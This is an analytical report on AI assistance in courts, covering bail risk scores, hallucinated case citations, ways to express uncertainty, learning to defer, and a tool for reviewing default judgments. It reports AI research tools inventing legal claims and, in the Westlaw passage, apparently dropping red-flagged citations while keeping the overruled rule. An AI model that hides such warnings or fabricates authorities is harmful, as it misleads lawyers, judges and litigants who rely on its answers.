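Judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city disagreed with between 18% and 25% of the recommendations they saw, while the lawyers in well-known sanction cases filed AI text without reading the cases it cited. This difference doesn't show that judges are more careful than lawyers, because the errors in Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's orders came from their own chambers. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas also describes a July 2026 decision of India's Supreme Court about an insolvency ruling that relied on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The nonexistent authorities came from the tribunal's own research, and the first appeal did not catch them.

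How judges and lawyers respond to AI advice depends more on the kind of help it gives than on their profession. A bail judge has to decide whether to release a defendant even when there is no risk score, and so usually has a view to compare the score with. Disagreeing takes no extra work, because the judge only has to choose the other option. An AI-written draft replaces the research and writing during which a lawyer would have formed a view. To disagree with the draft, the lawyer has to find and read the cases, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

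The experiment with Spanish participants supports this explanation, because wrong advice did less harm to people who had already reached their own verdict. But in the second Minnesota trial, students who had used AI for their first memo understood the law as well as the others did, so using a draft doesn't have to prevent a person from thinking. Those students were working from a fixed set of real sources, though, and a lawyer who asks a chatbot to find the cases may have nothing to compare the draft with.

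A second explanation is that the contrast comes partly from which cases researchers can see. Researchers studying risk scores see every case, including those in which the judge agreed with the score. With court filings, they see only the errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about, not those that lawyers removed before filing. Charlotin told Scientific American in the first half of 2026 that additions to his database had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. That doesn't show whether lawyers had become more careful, because AI use was growing at the same time.

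Selection probably explains much of the apparent difference in how often people check, but it cannot explain why a lawyer who doubted *Varghese* still relied on it. The lack of a first opinion seems to explain cases like that better.

The two sets of findings also have more in common than the contrast suggests. Rejecting advice often is different from rejecting the right advice. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm no more accurately than chance, and the strongest warnings made lay people reject good predictions more than bad ones. In neither field is there much evidence that people can reliably tell a wrong output from a right one by looking at it. The studies vary in how directly they test this:

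| Study | Who took part | Evidence on whether people caught wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Engel and Grgić-Hlača | Lay people with jury experience | Direct, since the outcomes were known |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Lay people | Direct, since the outcomes were known |
| Agudo and colleagues | Lay people | Direct, since the researchers made the advice wrong |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judges | Indirect, from the average change in errors |
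| Angelova and colleagues | Judges | Indirect, from the results of overrides |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Judges | Very little, since judges also had other aims |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Judges | None |
| *AI-Powered Lawyering* | Law students | Indirect, from invented material in the finished work |
| Boston University study | Students | Shows who checked, not who found the error |

All the direct evidence comes from studies of lay people judging risk or guilt. None of these studies gave practising lawyers or judges a draft with known errors and recorded what they did with it.

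A court or large firm could run such a test with volunteers. Half would receive a memo containing a few planted errors, such as a real case cited for the wrong outcome. The other half would write their own short answer before seeing the same memo. Logging the sources each person opened would help separate people who never looked at the case from those who read it and still believed the memo. The first group needs more time or a reason to check, while the tool should show the second group the relevant passage more clearly.

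## Wording uncertainty so that a lawyer or judge can act on it

One answer that Magesh and colleagues collected from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research included the claim that Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional". The deadlines apply to creditors who want a particular debt to survive the bankruptcy. Rule 4007 contains no such statement, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) suggests that the deadlines are not jurisdictional.

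The difference could decide a case. If the deadline were jurisdictional, a debtor could object to a late complaint at any stage, even on appeal. If it isn't, a debtor who waits too long loses the objection. Andrew Kontrick raised a similar deadline only after the bankruptcy court had ruled against him, and the Supreme Court held that he was too late. A debtor's lawyer who believed the Westlaw answer could make the same mistake.

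A tool whose checks cast doubt on such a claim could show that doubt in several forms:

| Form | Example | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI answers may contain mistakes." | Costs almost nothing to add |
| Hedge in the sentence | "Rule 4007's deadlines may be jurisdictional." | Stays with the sentence when someone copies it |
| Percentage | "Confidence: 30%" | Easy to compare with a threshold |
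| Fixed scale of words | "Unlikely", from a published list of five terms | Quicker to read than a number, and more consistent than free wording |
| Flag on the claim | "Rule 4007 contains no such statement. Open *Kontrick*, page 447." | Shows what to check and where |

### Disclaimers and hedges

The disclaimer is the least useful of these. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found disclaimers ineffective even among 52 mostly young, highly educated and technically literate people. The study was small, relied on people's own ratings, and didn't measure whether anyone read the disclaimer. But its result fits the finding that Wisconsin's court-mandated warnings didn't change bail decisions.

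Readers interpret the same hedging word very differently. According to older research summarised in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are more severe. "The claim may be out of time" could therefore sound more likely than "the page number may be wrong", even if the tool's estimate is the same for both.

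Legal writing is full of words such as "may" and "generally", so when an AI tool uses one, a reader often can't tell whether it reflects unsettled law or the tool's uncertainty. Readers also can't infer much from a missing hedge, because models rarely hedge and choose their hedging words inconsistently, according to studies cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026).

Hedges can work if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read a worker's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces. They rated how correct each reply seemed and how confident it sounded, both from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much higher they rated correct replies than wrong ones:

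| Style of reply | Apparent confidence | Gap between correct and wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described in more detail | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The self-hedged replies sounded about as unsure as the hedged ones but helped readers much less, so sounding unsure is not enough. The self-hedged replies were less helpful most likely because they more often expressed doubt in the wrong places. The detailed replies helped more than the self-hedged ones without sounding any less confident, presumably because they gave readers something to check. Puzzle pieces are very different from case law, and the self-hedged group was an exploratory addition of 42 people. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer "the search found no case from this state" to "this may be incorrect".

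### Percentages and fixed scales

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that readers find uncertainty more natural when it is expressed in words, but that numbers are less ambiguous. The paper also reports that a model trained to state its confidence as a number did about as well as models trained to use words. A developer can therefore choose the form that readers understand best.

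Readers may misunderstand confidence percentages. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

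Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. Some screenshots showed only the answer, and others added source icons or some sign of confidence. The researchers set the confidence to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

Across all the confidence indicators, participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference is tiny, given that the percentage version showed either 85% or 30%. Percentages also produced slightly less initial trust than plain "high" or "low" labels. Nothing was at stake for the participants, and they couldn't open a source, so lawyers might pay more attention. But a developer shouldn't assume that a lawyer who sees "30%" will stop and check.

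In one of the low-confidence versions, the chatbot did a calculation using Newton's second law, then warned that there might be disagreement "in the math world". This hedge was useless because there is no such disagreement, and the real risk was a mistake in the formula. A legal tool that responds to every doubt with "courts may differ" would mislead readers in the same way.

A fixed scale avoids some of the confusion. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. "Possible" seems a poor choice given the range of 17% to 89%, so a legal tool could replace it with "about even". The tool should print the range for each term beside the answer, and state whether the term describes how likely a court is to rule a certain way or how likely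 the tool's statement is to be accurate.

### Flags on single claims

Flagging the uncertain parts of an answer saves the reader from rechecking all of it. But *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unflagged text. That assumption is especially dangerous when the tool bases its flags on how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, because a false claim that appears in every answer will get no flag.

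The most worrying evidence comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where to show uncertainty in an answer. Marking individual tokens (words or parts of words) as uncertain made people agree with the AI more. Marking stated relationships, which is closer to flagging a legal claim, made people click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

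A flag that only colours a sentence orange could therefore reduce checking. The flag should instead send the reader to a specific page. A link alone may not be enough, because research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when the source gives weak support. Quoting the relevant passage makes weak support easier to notice. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts, which took less effort to check.

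### The confidence levels of US tax opinions

Tax lawyers and accountants already usually state one of several standard levels of confidence in a tax opinion, which is written advice on whether a tax treatment would survive a challenge. The percentages below come from the law firm Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*. They assume that the tax authority examines the issue, so the low chance of an audit doesn't raise them.

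| Level | Approximate chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Will | Nearly assured |
| Should | 60% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | 40% |
| Reasonable basis | 20% to 25% |
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% |

The confidence levels used in tax advice have legal consequences. AICPA & CIMA's *Levels of Confidence for Tax Return Positions Chart* (2019) describes a confidence level as the level of authority needed to avoid a penalty. According to The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, a preparer generally needs substantial authority for a position on a tax return. A reasonable basis is enough if the return adequately discloses the position, while a tax shelter requires "more likely than not". The "should" level is an exception because, according to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*, it has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations.

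The percentages are less settled than the table suggests. Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* puts "reasonable basis" at about one in three, while *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* puts it at 10% to 20%. Tax Notes Federal's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* (2019) acknowledges that, for the same position, one competent adviser could choose "more likely than not" and another "should".

A legal research tool could borrow the method behind these levels and weigh the authorities for and against a position before choosing a word. But borrowing the words themselves would be a mistake, because readers could misunderstand them. "Substantial authority" sounds like strong support to a reader outside tax law, but it describes a position that will probably lose. "Should" is also ambiguous, since "the court should enforce the clause" could mean that enforcement is about 60% likely or that the law requires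 it.

"More likely than not" is the riskiest phrase because it is also the standard to which a party must usually prove facts in American civil cases. If a tool drafts "more likely than not, the driver was negligent" for a judge, the sentence reads as a finding the judge made after weighing the evidence. It may only be the tool's estimate that the odds of that outcome are slightly better than even.

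"More likely than not" is also misleading for questions of law, because a judge doesn't decide what Rule 4007 means by asking whether a party has proved its reading to 51%. Anyone who thinks a wrong citation is much worse than an unnecessary review should want a person to review an answer that is only just more likely than not to be correct.

A safer scale would describe the authorities the tool found, with levels such as "binding authority supports this", "courts disagree", "only persuasive authority found" and "contrary authority found". A lawyer can check these labels by reading the cases, but can't confirm from a single case that 60% was the right probability for a prediction.

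### Citator signals

Citators offer a better model for flags, because each signal marks a particular case and points to a later decision. A red flag in Westlaw's KeyCite means a case is no longer good law on at least one point. A lawyer who sees it knows to open the later decision and find out which point it affects.

A citator's signal describes a case, not the claim someone cites it for. A red-flagged case may still be sound on the point cited. Conversely, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated abortion-law standard and linked it to a case that had a positive signal in Shepard's.

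A tool can also hide the warning that a case has been overruled. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. In an answer about when courts of equity can decide related legal issues, it described an exception whose wording appeared only in a Missouri decision. The state's supreme court had overruled that decision on the same point. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and then left out citations with red flags. Including the bad citation would have served the reader better, because its red flag would have exposed the error.

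A tool should keep the case and its signal next to the claim. It shouldn't use the citator's red flag for its own inferences, because lawyers would think an editor had recorded the problem. A separate label, such as "possible conflict found by AI", would avoid this.

### A flag for the bankruptcy deadline

For the false statement about Rule 4007, the output could look like this. The search details are invented, but the law comes from the rules and the opinion:

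> Rule 4007 does not state that the deadlines for complaints about particular debts are jurisdictional. That claim seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision. *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443 (2004), is contrary authority. It held that the deadline in Rule 4004, for objecting to the discharge of all debts, is not jurisdictional (page 447). The Court described the time limits in Rule 4007(c) as essentially the same (page 448, footnote 3), but did not rule on them. Rule 9030 also provides that the bankruptcy rules do not extend or limit the courts' jurisdiction. The search covered current bankruptcy rules and Supreme Court opinions, up to 1 December 2026, but not appeals court decisions since 2004 or citators. The first pages to check are *Kontrick*, 447–448, including footnote 3, and then a decision on Rule 4007(c) from your circuit. A debtor who objects in time may still defeat a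 late complaint.

The output does not say that the Court in *Kontrick* held Rule 4007's deadlines not to be jurisdictional, because that would replace an invented rule with a misrepresented case. Rule 9030 also supports the conclusion that these deadlines are not jurisdictional. Its current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure*, has been in force since December 2024.

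There is no percentage because a single "15%" wouldn't show whether the uncertainty was about the text of Rule 4007, which anyone can check, or about how a court would treat the deadline.

The tool should replace the false sentence in the draft with a flag, so that nobody copies the sentence into a brief without the warning. The flag should be short, because research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that longer explanations make users more confident even when the answer is no more accurate. The tool could show only the claim, the problem and the page to open, with the rest one click away.

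### When the search finds no authority

*Kontrick* left open whether a court may excuse a late complaint for reasons of fairness. Suppose a law clerk asks about this, and the tool finds no ruling from the clerk's own circuit:

> I found no decision from this circuit's court of appeals on whether a bankruptcy court may excuse a late complaint under Rule 4007(c), and I draw no conclusion on that question. I searched this circuit's published opinions in CourtListener, up to 1 December 2026, for "4007(c)" with "equitable", "tolling" or "excuse". I did not search unpublished opinions, lower courts, Westlaw or Lexis. *Kontrick* did not decide the question (page 457), but its footnote 11 lists appeals courts that had disagreed by 2004. On Rule 4007(c), the Second and Seventh Circuits allowed exceptions, while the Fifth and Eleventh did not. These rulings do not bind this court, and later decisions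 may have changed them. The next steps would be to read footnote 11, check the four appeals court cases in a citator, and then search Westlaw or Lexis for unpublished decisions from this circuit.

The list of places the tool did not search matters most here, because it stops the clerk from reading "no decision found" as "no decision exists". The tool also avoids turning the split into a 50% chance, because having two courts on each side in 2004 is weak evidence of how a different court would rule today.

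### Whether readers will ignore the flags

A lawyer who sees many flags may stop reading them, especially if the first few are false alarms. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. *The Transparency Trap* leaves for future research whether people get used to disclaimers and whether warnings about specific claims work better. An earlier experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested disclaimers and highlighting with questions from the US law school admission test, but it measured how much people relied on the advice, not whether they checked it.

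The objection is serious. In the Princeton study of citation checking, GPT-5 with search wrongly flagged roughly four in ten correct citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 authorities, two of them wrong, would get about 17 flags, about 15 of them false. Checking every flag at 15 minutes each would take a lawyer more than four hours and find at most two errors.

The tool can reduce this burden by treating evidence against a claim differently from a failure to confirm it. It should flag problems in the text when a quotation is missing from the cited opinion or a Supreme Court case contradicts the claim. It can put a page number that it couldn't check on a separate list. The top of the draft should give the number of items on that list, so that readers don't assume everything unflagged is safe.

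A firm can also record how often lawyers open the source behind each type of flag and how often they then correct something. If flags about page numbers almost never lead to a correction, the firm can move them to the list. For deadlines and other points that could end a case, the tool could require the lawyer to open the source before dismissing the flag. Research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* suggests that making people stop and think can reduce over-reliance, but stopping to think takes effort, so a tool should require it sparingly.

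Sometimes a tool will raise many flags because the draft is bad. If it drafts a brief and finds contrary authority for 10 of the 40 citations, it should withhold the draft and give the lawyer the research, because starting again would probably take the lawyer less time than repairing the draft.

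## Deciding which questions to leave to the judge

A tool can decide whether to abstain based only on its own confidence. To decide whether to defer, it also needs an estimate of how well the person would answer and a rule for which questions the law reserves for that person. A tool that is only 60% sure may still be the better source if the person would do worse.

### Comparing the tool with the person

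Machine-learning researchers call the first part of this problem learning to defer. The developer trains a rule that chooses, for each case, between the tool's answer and the person's, so that the total loss is as small as possible:

Total loss = Σ [ (1 − dᵢ) × mᵢ + dᵢ × hᵢ ]

Here dᵢ is 1 if the tool passes case i to the person and 0 if the tool answers. The loss from the tool's answer is mᵢ, and the loss from the person's answer is hᵢ, which can include the time the person spends. The thresholds based on k were simpler because they assumed that the reviewer always finds the right answer.

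Suppose a judge has two questions about a defendant, and each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1:

| Question | Tool is right | Judge is right | With an 80% confidence threshold | With learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant miss court? | 60% | 55% | Judge answers | Tool answers |
| Does the old conviction in the file belong to this defendant? | 85% | 97% | Tool answers | Judge answers |
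| Expected errors | | | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43 |

The threshold assigns both questions wrongly. It leaves the judge to make a forecast that the tool would make slightly better, while the tool answers a question that the judge could probably settle by asking the defendant.

Estimating hᵢ is the hard part because it requires a record of past decisions with known outcomes. Even the large mid-Atlantic bail study could not identify the better judges, so a rule tuned to each judge would be mostly guesswork.

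The formula also has no term for authority. Even if the tool forecasts missed court dates better than the judge, it has no power to release anyone. The developer has to add a fixed rule that sets dᵢ to 1 for every question the law reserves for the judge. The tool can still supply its forecast as evidence.

Appeals judges have begun to comment on this boundary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes an opinion by Judge Edith Jones about a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI to help with a Texas election-law case. Jones wrote, in words borrowed from Senator Grassley, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". She was not certain that the interview was about the case before her.

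### Advising only when the advice is likely to help

A bail judge has to decide every case, so the choice is when the software should show its estimate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) starts with data from an earlier experiment in which lay people estimated a defendant's risk, saw a program's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the program's. In about a third of those cases, seeing the program's estimate made the person's final estimate worse.

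Noti and Chen trained a second program to predict when the risk program's advice would help. They used 6,250 estimates that people had made without advice, and labelled each one "advise" if the risk program's estimate was closer to the true outcome and "do not advise" if it was not. They then recruited 1,096 people online, who each assessed 50 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of their release.

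The table compares the five arrangements. The score is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The risk program alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the program's estimate | Score | Share of advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the second program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
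| Only when it was closer to the true outcome | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Selective advice did better than constant advice by only 0.011. The second program was right 74% of the time about whether to show the advice. No real system could achieve the score in the last row, because it depends on knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much could be gained from better selection.

Participants accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time. Most of that increase probably came from the advice being rarer, because people accepted randomly timed advice nearly as often as well-timed advice. This could be dangerous if the program shows advice at the wrong times, since people would then follow advice that was worse than their own first estimate.

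Selective advice also changed the kinds of errors participants made, which the score doesn't show. With selective advice, they wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as likely to break them, down from 38% with constant advice. But they failed to identify 51% of those who did break the terms, up from 42%. The training labels reflected only which estimate was closer, so a court that considers a wrongful release worse than a wrongful detention would have to change the labels to account for that.

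### When rejecting a recommendation has a cost

Advice can change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may be criticized if the defendant then commits a crime, but judges are rarely criticized for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, because nobody learns that the detention was unnecessary. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out the consequences mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

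Let a be the harm of detaining someone who would have attended court and committed no crime, and b the harm of releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime. A judge who weighs only these harms should release a defendant whose risk is at most a/(a + b), which is 50% if the harms are equal.

Suppose the judge also suffers a personal loss, x, but only when a release goes wrong after the software recommended detention. For defendants the software recommends detaining, the judge's limit falls to a/(a + b + x). If a, b and x all equal 1, it falls from 50% to 33%. The judge will then detain a defendant whose risk they put at 40%, even though release would be the better decision.

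McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as x grows, judges follow the recommendation at least as often, while their decisions never improve and can get worse. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. Remedies include recommending detention less often and withholding risk scores that fall in a middle band.

Their example of the second remedy divides the information equally between the software and the judge. Each has a number between 0 and 1 that the other can't see directly, and the defendant's true risk is the average of the two. The software's score is its best estimate without the judge's number, so it always lies between 25% and 75%. Here are two defendants near the middle, with all three costs again equal to 1:

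| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Software's number | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Software's score | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Judge's number | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| True risk | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Best decision | Release | Release |
| Decision if the judge sees the score | Detain | Release |
| Decision if the judge does not see it | Release | Detain |

The first defendant's score is just above 50%, so it works as a recommendation to detain, and the judge's limit falls to 33%. Withholding the score leads to the right decision. In the second defendant's case, the judge gets the decision wrong because withholding the score removes useful information.

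The gains outweigh the losses when the band is narrow. For example, showing a software score of 0.55 leads to a wrongful detention whenever the judge's number is between about 0.12 and 0.45. Withholding a score this close to the middle causes a mistake only if the judge's number is within a range 0.05 wide.

The result depends on what the judge infers when the software gives no score. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge treats a missing score as the average risk in the band, which is 50% here. At that level neither decision goes against the software, so the judge faces no personal penalty for either. If the band ran from 55% to 70%, a judge who knew its limits would read a missing score as a recommendation to detain.

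A court that withholds scores within a certain band should tell judges where that band begins and ends. Otherwise, a judge might take a missing score to mean that the software had found nothing against the defendant. The court should also use a different notice when a score is missing because the defendant's record is incomplete.

McLaughlin and Spiess did not test this theory on judges. If rejecting a recommendation has no personal downside for judges, withholding a useful score only makes their decisions worse. The judge in Dane County rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so any such downside there was not strong enough to prevent frequent rejections. Before adopting the practice, a court could withhold mid-range scores in randomly selected cases and compare the results.

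### Sentencing and credibility

A better estimate of confidence would not help with some questions. A statute may allow any sentence from two to ten years, and two careful judges can lawfully choose four years and six years for the same crime. If a tool reports 90% confidence in a sentence of five years, the figure can at most describe what judges usually do. Knowing this may help a judge avoid an unusually harsh sentence, but it isn't a reason to give this defendant five years.

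Human discretion has well-known faults. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a study of Israeli parole boards in which the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% after a food break and fell to nearly zero by the next break. The order of the cases may explain part of that drop. In separate experiments, the number rolled on rigged dice affected the sentences participants chose.

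Language models would bring different biases. In the same paper, models showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning that a good impression of one of a person's traits had less influence on how they judged the rest. But they showed a larger virtuous-victim effect, a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. A model might therefore give less weight than a person would to a defendant's good job, and more to how the file describes the victim.

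As with a bail order, a tool can still lay out the statutory factors, the evidence, and the range of sentences in comparable cases. It should probably not propose a number, because if a roll of the dice can influence a sentence, a figure from official software surely can too.

Credibility is a similar question, because the law gives weight to the judge's position as well as accuracy. In American federal civil cases, appeals courts must give due regard to the trial judge's opportunity to assess witnesses. A tool that reads only the transcript lacks that opportunity. It can point out that a witness called the traffic light red on page 40 and green on page 112, and leave the judge to decide whether the witness was lying, confused or misheard.

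### Contested meanings

In the best-known use of a chatbot by a judge, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy. Newsom described the exercise in a separate opinion, but the models' answers did not determine the outcome. He later tried the same approach in a criminal case on the phrase "physically restrained", whose meaning affected the length of the defendant's prison sentence.

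Kieffaber (2026) compares the *Snell* opinion to when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The comparison is generous because, unlike a chess game, a dispute about a word may not have an agreed winner.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) make that objection in detail in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate readings and a model gives only one. Asking a model whether the trampoline is landscaping assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the first is also wrong, because "landscaping" could mean changing how land looks, maintaining its plants, or altering the environment more broadly, and the outcome of the case depends on which reading the court adopts.

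The model answered that installing such a trampoline can be considered part of landscaping, but it gave the opposite answer to other prompts. Either way, the answer looked like a fact about English, with no sign that other readings were possible. A judge who chooses between readings has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal.

Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often models do this or whether it changes rulings. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful at all.

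There is a reasonable case for letting a tool state its answer. Supporters say that a model trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing may be a better guide than a judge's intuition to how most people use a word. They also expect it to be cheap and consistent, and to make it harder for judges to pick the dictionary that supports the reading they prefer. A judge has to choose one reading, so a list of possibilities may only postpone the choice, and it could make a weak reading look as sound as a strong one.

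The claim of consistency is the weakest part of this case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated, a classic dispute in legal theory. In the baseline test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

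Both models have since been replaced, but the result shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of model. A judge who wanted a particular outcome could choose a model that supports it as easily as choosing a dictionary with a favorable definition.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. That seems too broad if it rules out asking a model to find readings that the judge and the parties have missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing several readings side by side, with a short rationale for each and a note on where they differ. They also describe a content-moderation system that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to human reviewers if the verdicts differ.

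For *Snell*, a tool could explain that the trampoline counts as landscaping if the word covers any reshaping of the ground, may not count if it means improving a garden's appearance, and doesn't count if it means looking after plants. For each reading, the tool could quote the policy wording, dictionary entries and cases that support it, so the judge could see which reading had real support.

When the parties disagree about which reading applies, the tool should by default leave the choice to the judge. If a binding decision has already settled the question, the tool should say so and cite the decision, because presenting a settled question as open is also an error. How people most often use a word is a question of fact, so the tool can answer it if it shows the evidence and does not present common usage as the legal meaning.

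### How GPT-4o compared with federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The four versions of the appeal differed in whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

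Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, while the judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the researchers' interpretation that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. The researchers also reason that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided like a student and students are presumably worse at judging than professionals.

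That reasoning is weak, because the experiment had no correct answer to compare the decisions with. Sympathy for a defendant can lead a judge to notice that a rule is unjust, but it can also be favouritism. The sample was also small, with 31 judges split across four versions, or about eight for each. The experiment shows that GPT-4o and the judges responded to different things, but not which of them decided better.

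In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. A court could reasonably ask a tool to answer that kind of question and have a judge check the answer.

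Posner would still keep a human judge for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is an argument about authority, since a coin flip is no more accurate when a judge does it. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision. He acknowledges a similar gap between how judges reach decisions and how they publicly justify them. But a judge has to sign the reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision.

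### A tool for reviewing default judgments

A court enters a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In California debt collection cases, defendants respond less than 9% of the time, so usually no defendant points out when a claim is too old or the amount is wrong. Staff at the Los Angeles court receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments each year and have only a few minutes for each.

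In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. In 37 cases, the court should have required the company to correct its papers first. In four, it should have awarded less money, and in another four it should have refused judgment.

The Stanford-led team built a tool called the Default Assistant to help staff check seven requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, the software retrieves relevant pages from the file, and GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables that matter. The software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with an explanation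 that links to the highlighted passages.

Staff attorneys and judges check the passages and make the decision. The tool also takes the legal standard from the court. Several of the court's judges were considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which would change what counts as adequate evidence. The team designed the software so that it can add or change a requirement once the judges decide how to read the rules.

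The team tested the tool on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with or without it. Students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. They correctly rejected 86% of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 79% for students without it. On the date of the last payment, students with the tool were right 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the tool alone and 78% for students without it, so combining the two seems to have corrected some of the mistakes each made alone.

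However, students using the tool caught slightly fewer defects in the debtor's address and in the balance owed, though these differences came from one or two cases each. The study marked a requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time before checking it. Students without the tool worked more slowly, so this may account for part of their lower accuracy. A court should mark such requirements as unchecked, because a defendant could lose wages over one that nobody had reviewed.

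The Default Assistant gives a recommendation on every requirement, so staff under pressure may look only at the ones it flags. The students had ten minutes for each case, but court staff may have only four. In a separate random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none over these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The staff had the authority to reject those six but apparently lacked the time to find the defects. In the learning-to-defer formula, this lack of time makes hᵢ larger. The team plans a year-long study in the court, which could show whether staff still open the cited pages after months of using the tool.

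## Training a model to abstain

A language model that has no good answer to a question will usually give a bad one rather than abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that the text never mentioned. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The volume and page number of an obscure ruling are the same kind of fact.

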